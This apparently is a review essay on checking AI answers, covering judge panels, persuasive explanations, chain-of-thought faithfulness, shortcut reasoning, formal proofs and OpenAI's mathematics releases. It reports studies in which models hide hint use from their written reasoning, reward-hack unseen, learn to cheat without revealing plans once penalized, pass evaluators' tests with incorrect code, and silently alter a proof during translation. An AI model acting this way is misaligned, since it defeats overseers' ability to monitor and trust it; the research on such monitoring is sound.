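AI judges who discussed a debate tended to follow the majority. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an outnumbered judge changed its answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the outnumbered judge gave way 54% of the time, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Outnumbered judges who were right gave way somewhat more often than those who were wrong, even though they had been more confident, but this difference could be due to chance.

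Panels of seven judges drawn from several different models did better. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%, and outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a wrong answer (28%) than a right one (11%). The researchers also gave the judges on these panels different ages, backgrounds and other personal details to act out, so the improvement may have come from the mix of models, the mix of characters or both.

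## Explanations, visible reasoning and independent checks

People who ask an AI system a question get an answer with an explanation, and many systems also show reasoning they wrote before answering. People rarely hear from an opposing advocate. An explanation is useful to a reader who can't judge the answer directly if explanations of right answers look different from those of wrong ones, or if it contains something she can check herself.

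### How explanations affect confidence

*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test with 500 commonsense questions. The researchers told language models to argue that a wrong answer was definitely correct. For example, the official answer to a question about what the government sometimes has too much of was "control", but ChatGPT argued for "trouble". People rated how convincing the wrong answers were, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanations. GPT-4's explanations raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53, while those of two other models raised it by only 0.06 and 0.10.

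The two small gains deserve little weight. All three models defended the same wrong answers, so the ratings before any explanation should have been about equal, but they ranged from 2.96 to 3.74. The researchers also chose wrong answers that were nearly as good as the official ones, as the "trouble" example shows.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right, and people generally overestimated it. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then reworded the explanations so that the confidence of the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. This brought people's estimates closer to the model's actual accuracy. The remedy works only if the model's probabilities are informative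 and the developer is willing to let the model sound unsure.

Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2025) had an AI system classify news headlines as true or false, with or without an explanation. Deceptive explanations, which defended a wrong classification, changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did and misled people more than a wrong classification alone. Honest explanations may have changed beliefs less partly because readers who already lean towards the truth have less room to move further towards it. But participants found an explanation less credible when its reason didn't support its conclusion, so they did notice some bad logic.

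### Explanations that readers can check

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) tested several features of explanations on 308 people. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

An explanation that only makes people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is right, can still help if the system is usually right. Suppose that without explanations people accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and that with explanations they accept 95% and 85%. If 70% of the system's answers are right, explanations raise the share of correct decisions from 68% to 71%, but if only 40% are right, they lower it from 56% to 47%. Such explanations therefore do the most harm on hard questions, where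 the system is wrong more often and people most need help.

Explanations help people more when checking them is easier than answering the question. In experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), people had to solve mazes with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced their reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Checking whether a highlighted path runs into a wall is much faster than solving a large maze. There is no similarly quick way to check a paragraph about why a company's profits will rise, however clear it is.

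### Whether written reasoning shows what produced the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this often makes their answers better. Readers who treat this text as a record of how the model reached its answer may be misled, because developers usually reward a correct final answer rather than an accurate account of where it came from, and something can influence the answer without appearing in the text.

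In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were a remark that a professor favoured one option. Others placed the answer in the question's hidden data, or told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When a hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

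Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use it. A reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint swayed Claude should lower that only to about 43% after seeing no mention of it. Claude's reasoning was also longer when it left out the hint, averaging 2,064 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 1,439 when it mentioned the hint.

Chen and colleagues also trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the scoring rewarded that answer. The models learned to exploit the hint more than 99% of the time. In five of the six set-ups, they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases, so a person reading the reasoning would usually miss this reward hacking.

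These hints were easy to use, since the model only had to copy an answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) made the hints harder, so that a model needed several steps to use them. The steps then appeared in its reasoning, because it couldn't do the calculation without writing it down. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), concluded that the reasoning of most leading models at the time revealed misbehaviour fairly well but not perfectly, and generally better when the models reasoned at greater length. The models Chen tested date from early 2025, so the 25% and 39% may not hold for newer ones.

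Training can also teach a model to hide what it is doing. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that when they penalized a model for writing down plans to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to cheat without writing the plans down. A developer who wants to use the reasoning as evidence therefore has a reason not to train against it.

A reader needs an accurate account of what caused a model's answer if she wants to find out whether a professor's remark or a customer's race influenced it. She doesn't need that account if she only wants to know whether the answer is right and can check the argument. A proof can be valid even if the model guessed the result first and found the proof afterwards.

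### Right answers by the wrong method

A model can also reach a right answer with reasoning that doesn't establish it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in solutions to science problems. For example, a model might recall a likely formula and adjust its constants until they fit, or see a pattern in three cases and assume it always holds. A panel of AI judges classified solutions as relying on such shortcuts 2.2% of the time for easy textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Among answers to hard problems that counted as correct, the share relying on shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the older GPT-4.1.

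The panel agreed with human experts on about 75% of a sample of solutions. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their figures are lower bounds, but that doesn't follow for the smaller ones. With those error rates, the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever their true share was below about 30%, because it would wrongly flag more sound solutions than it would miss shortcuts. The increase with difficulty is large enough to hold despite these errors, but the 8.2% figure could be too high.

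A shortcut can also be evidence about a model's skills without being a reason to doubt its answer. In one problem, the model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, searched near 200,162 and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the model didn't use the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorization, so multiplying the six primes together proves that the answer is right.

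The published rates imply that Claude Opus 4.7 was right on about 42% of the problems whether or not the panel flagged a shortcut in its solution, so a flag did not help predict whether the answer was right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about 47% of the time when the panel found no shortcut and 26% when it found one, so a flag was a reason to doubt its answer.

Ren and colleagues then told three models to avoid shortcuts and to decline when they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, but the share of answers that were both right and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost correct answers had relied on shortcuts. When the models did answer, they were right only about 43% of the time, hardly better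 than before, so the more rigorous style did little to help readers judge which answers to trust.

### Kempe's proof

Mathematics has unusually strict standards of argument, but a bad proof can still convince its experts. In 1879 the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring countries share one. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

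Kempe started from the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He removed that country and supposed that four colours suffice for the rest. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free for the missing country. He then considered a missing country with four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it. He followed every chain of touching red and green countries from the red neighbour. If these chains don't reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green along them turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the missing country. If they do reach it, they block any chain of blue and yellow countries between the other two neighbours, so the same swap works with blue and yellow.

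All of that is correct. When a country has five neighbours, two of them may share a colour, say blue, and Kempe sometimes needed two swaps to get rid of both blues. He showed that each swap was safe on its own, then made both. In 1890 Percy Heawood produced a map of 25 countries on which making both swaps fails. One swap turns a green country blue and the other turns its yellow neighbour blue, so two neighbouring countries are both blue.

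A reader who checked Kempe's two swaps separately would have found no error in either. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Heawood had already used Kempe's method to prove that five colours are enough. So the mathematicians who believed Kempe were right about the theorem for eleven years, but his argument didn't prove it.

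### What a proof assistant checks

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean is currently the best known. Someone writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small central part of the program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and rules. A proof assistant would have rejected Kempe's double swap, because he didn't prove that the second swap is still safe after the first. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, a similar system.

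Formal checking also solves the problem of speakers trying many arguments and showing only the one that convinces. A proof assistant practically never accepts a proof of a false theorem, so it doesn't matter how many attempts an AI system made.

But the program checks only the formal statement, and somebody has to make sure that it matches what the mathematicians meant, which can be hard. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents 50 theorems from a leading journal, translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven more cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. A larger collection, FormalConjectures, contained 3,604 statements in October 2026 and had needed 511 corrections.

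Some errors make a statement true only because it applies to nothing. For example, Lean will accept a proof that every number both greater than 5 and less than 3 is prime, because there are no such numbers. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) proposes looking for such statements, and also putting numbers into a formula to see whether it holds. These checks catch some mistakes without relying on another model's opinion, but a statement can pass both and still be about the wrong thing.

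If the formal statement can be wrong, allowing many attempts becomes dangerous again, because a system that can't prove the intended theorem may eventually come across an easier version of it. One critic thinks something like this happened with Yang–Mills theory, a part of physics whose mathematical foundations are the subject of a million-dollar prize. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that a model had proved the theory's existence, which it described as part of the prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the Lean code proves a weak form of existence that the official problem explicitly excludes. Readers can settle this dispute by comparing the statement in the Lean code with the official problem, without having to find a wrong step in the proof.

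The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They wrote a deliberately faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorized the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to put the argument into Lean, it used the right factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but a reader who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the written proof would have been mistaken.

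Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a much more important case. In September 2026 OpenAI released a written proof, with a Lean version, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down. One estimate in the written proof requires control of four more derivatives of a function than it bounds, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five and so proves less. Another bound has a different form in Lean and a substantially different proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

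Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. This worst-case result doesn't show how often translations fail. In favour of formal checking, *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites Kallel and El Louadi's argument that the statements a person must read are only a small fraction of a formal proof. Comparing a page of definitions with what the mathematicians meant is much less work than checking a thousand pages of reasoning.

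### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls them "a broad range of new mathematical results". Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had formal proofs in Lean. It also reports that OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and admitted that results without formal proofs might contain errors.

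OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the errors, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found them in an internal audit.

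Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but only a small part of the checking can have been done in a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results that had no Lean proof. In late November, a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was still unverified. The number theorist Dongryul Kim, whose work the proof had simplified, said he didn't know whether anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

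The number of failed attempts also affects how far the unchecked results can be trusted. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Suppose that the model really solved 335 of them, and that for 1% of the others it wrote a wrong proof that got past the company's review. About 37 of the published results, or 10%, would then be wrong. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The failures make no difference for a result with a Lean proof and a correct formal statement.

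Other AI systems can do some of the checking. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, a program that found a mathematical mistake in each of 11 preprints released by OpenAI. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal models had missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that the preprints' main conclusions still held after revision. A theorem is often true even when a proof of it contains an error, as in Kempe's case.

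*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also describes a draft paper on another conjecture that went through twelve rounds of checking by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. None found an error. OSVerify then found one that affected three places, although it was running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each round had an independent 50% chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it in only one of 4,096 drafts. Most likely, the error was very hard for all three models to see, and twelve clean reports were little more evidence of correctness than one. OSVerify succeeded in these cases, so they don't show how often it misses errors.

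### Tests, sources and track records

Most questions have no formal proof, but several other checks also work whether or not the reader finds the explanation convincing.

| Check | What a good result establishes | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | A statement that doesn't say what was meant | Translating the proof and reading the statement |
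| Running tests | The program works on the tested inputs | Failures on other inputs | Writing tests that cover the likely failures |
| Looking up sources | The source exists and supports the claim | Errors in the source, and sources left out | Reading |
| Repeating an experiment | The result appears again | A flaw that both experiments share | Often as much as the original |
| Scored track record | How often the speaker has been right on similar questions | A change in the kind of question | Waiting for the answers |

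Formal proofs are becoming easier to produce. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it, according to Mint. By October 2, 2026, AI provers had submitted accepted formal proofs for 40 of the 50 theorems from the *Annals*. Reading the formal statement still requires someone who knows the subject.

The main difficulty with tests is coverage. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, it has a 37% chance of passing 100 randomly chosen tests, and it takes about 300 tests to bring that chance below 5%. This calculation assumes that the program's author didn't know the tests. Wen and colleagues trained a model to win approval, and it learned to write incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

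Looking up sources exposes invented legal cases, but a scientific paper may accurately cite an equation that is wrong in a real source. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system that addresses this by checking a derivation's steps mechanically and separately checking its starting equation against existing knowledge. The first check tests whether the argument is valid, and the second tests whether its premise is true, which a sound argument also requires.

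People can judge a source by its track record without understanding its arguments. Someone deciding whether to believe a weather forecaster can ignore the explanations and count how often the forecasts were right. But the record has to be fairly long. A system that is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions typically has to answer about 36 of them before its results favour skill over coin-tossing by 20 to 1. The reader also needs to know how many records somebody looked through before choosing this one, because if 1,000 people guess at ten such questions, about one will get them all right.

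A track record helps only people who learn the outcomes, as Jones and colleagues found with unreliable advisers. It also helps only on questions like the ones already scored, so a good record on short factual questions doesn't show that a model can predict the effects of a new law.

Some questions allow none of these checks. Nobody can rerun the twentieth century without the First World War, and forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to help anyone decide whom to believe now. No experiment will settle how much weight to give future generations. A reader can often check a date, a quotation or a calculation in an argument about such questions, but the conclusion may depend on how the parts fit together and on what the speaker left out. The model that promoted conspiracy theories with mostly accurate claims, in Costello and colleagues' third study, would have passed most checks of this kind.
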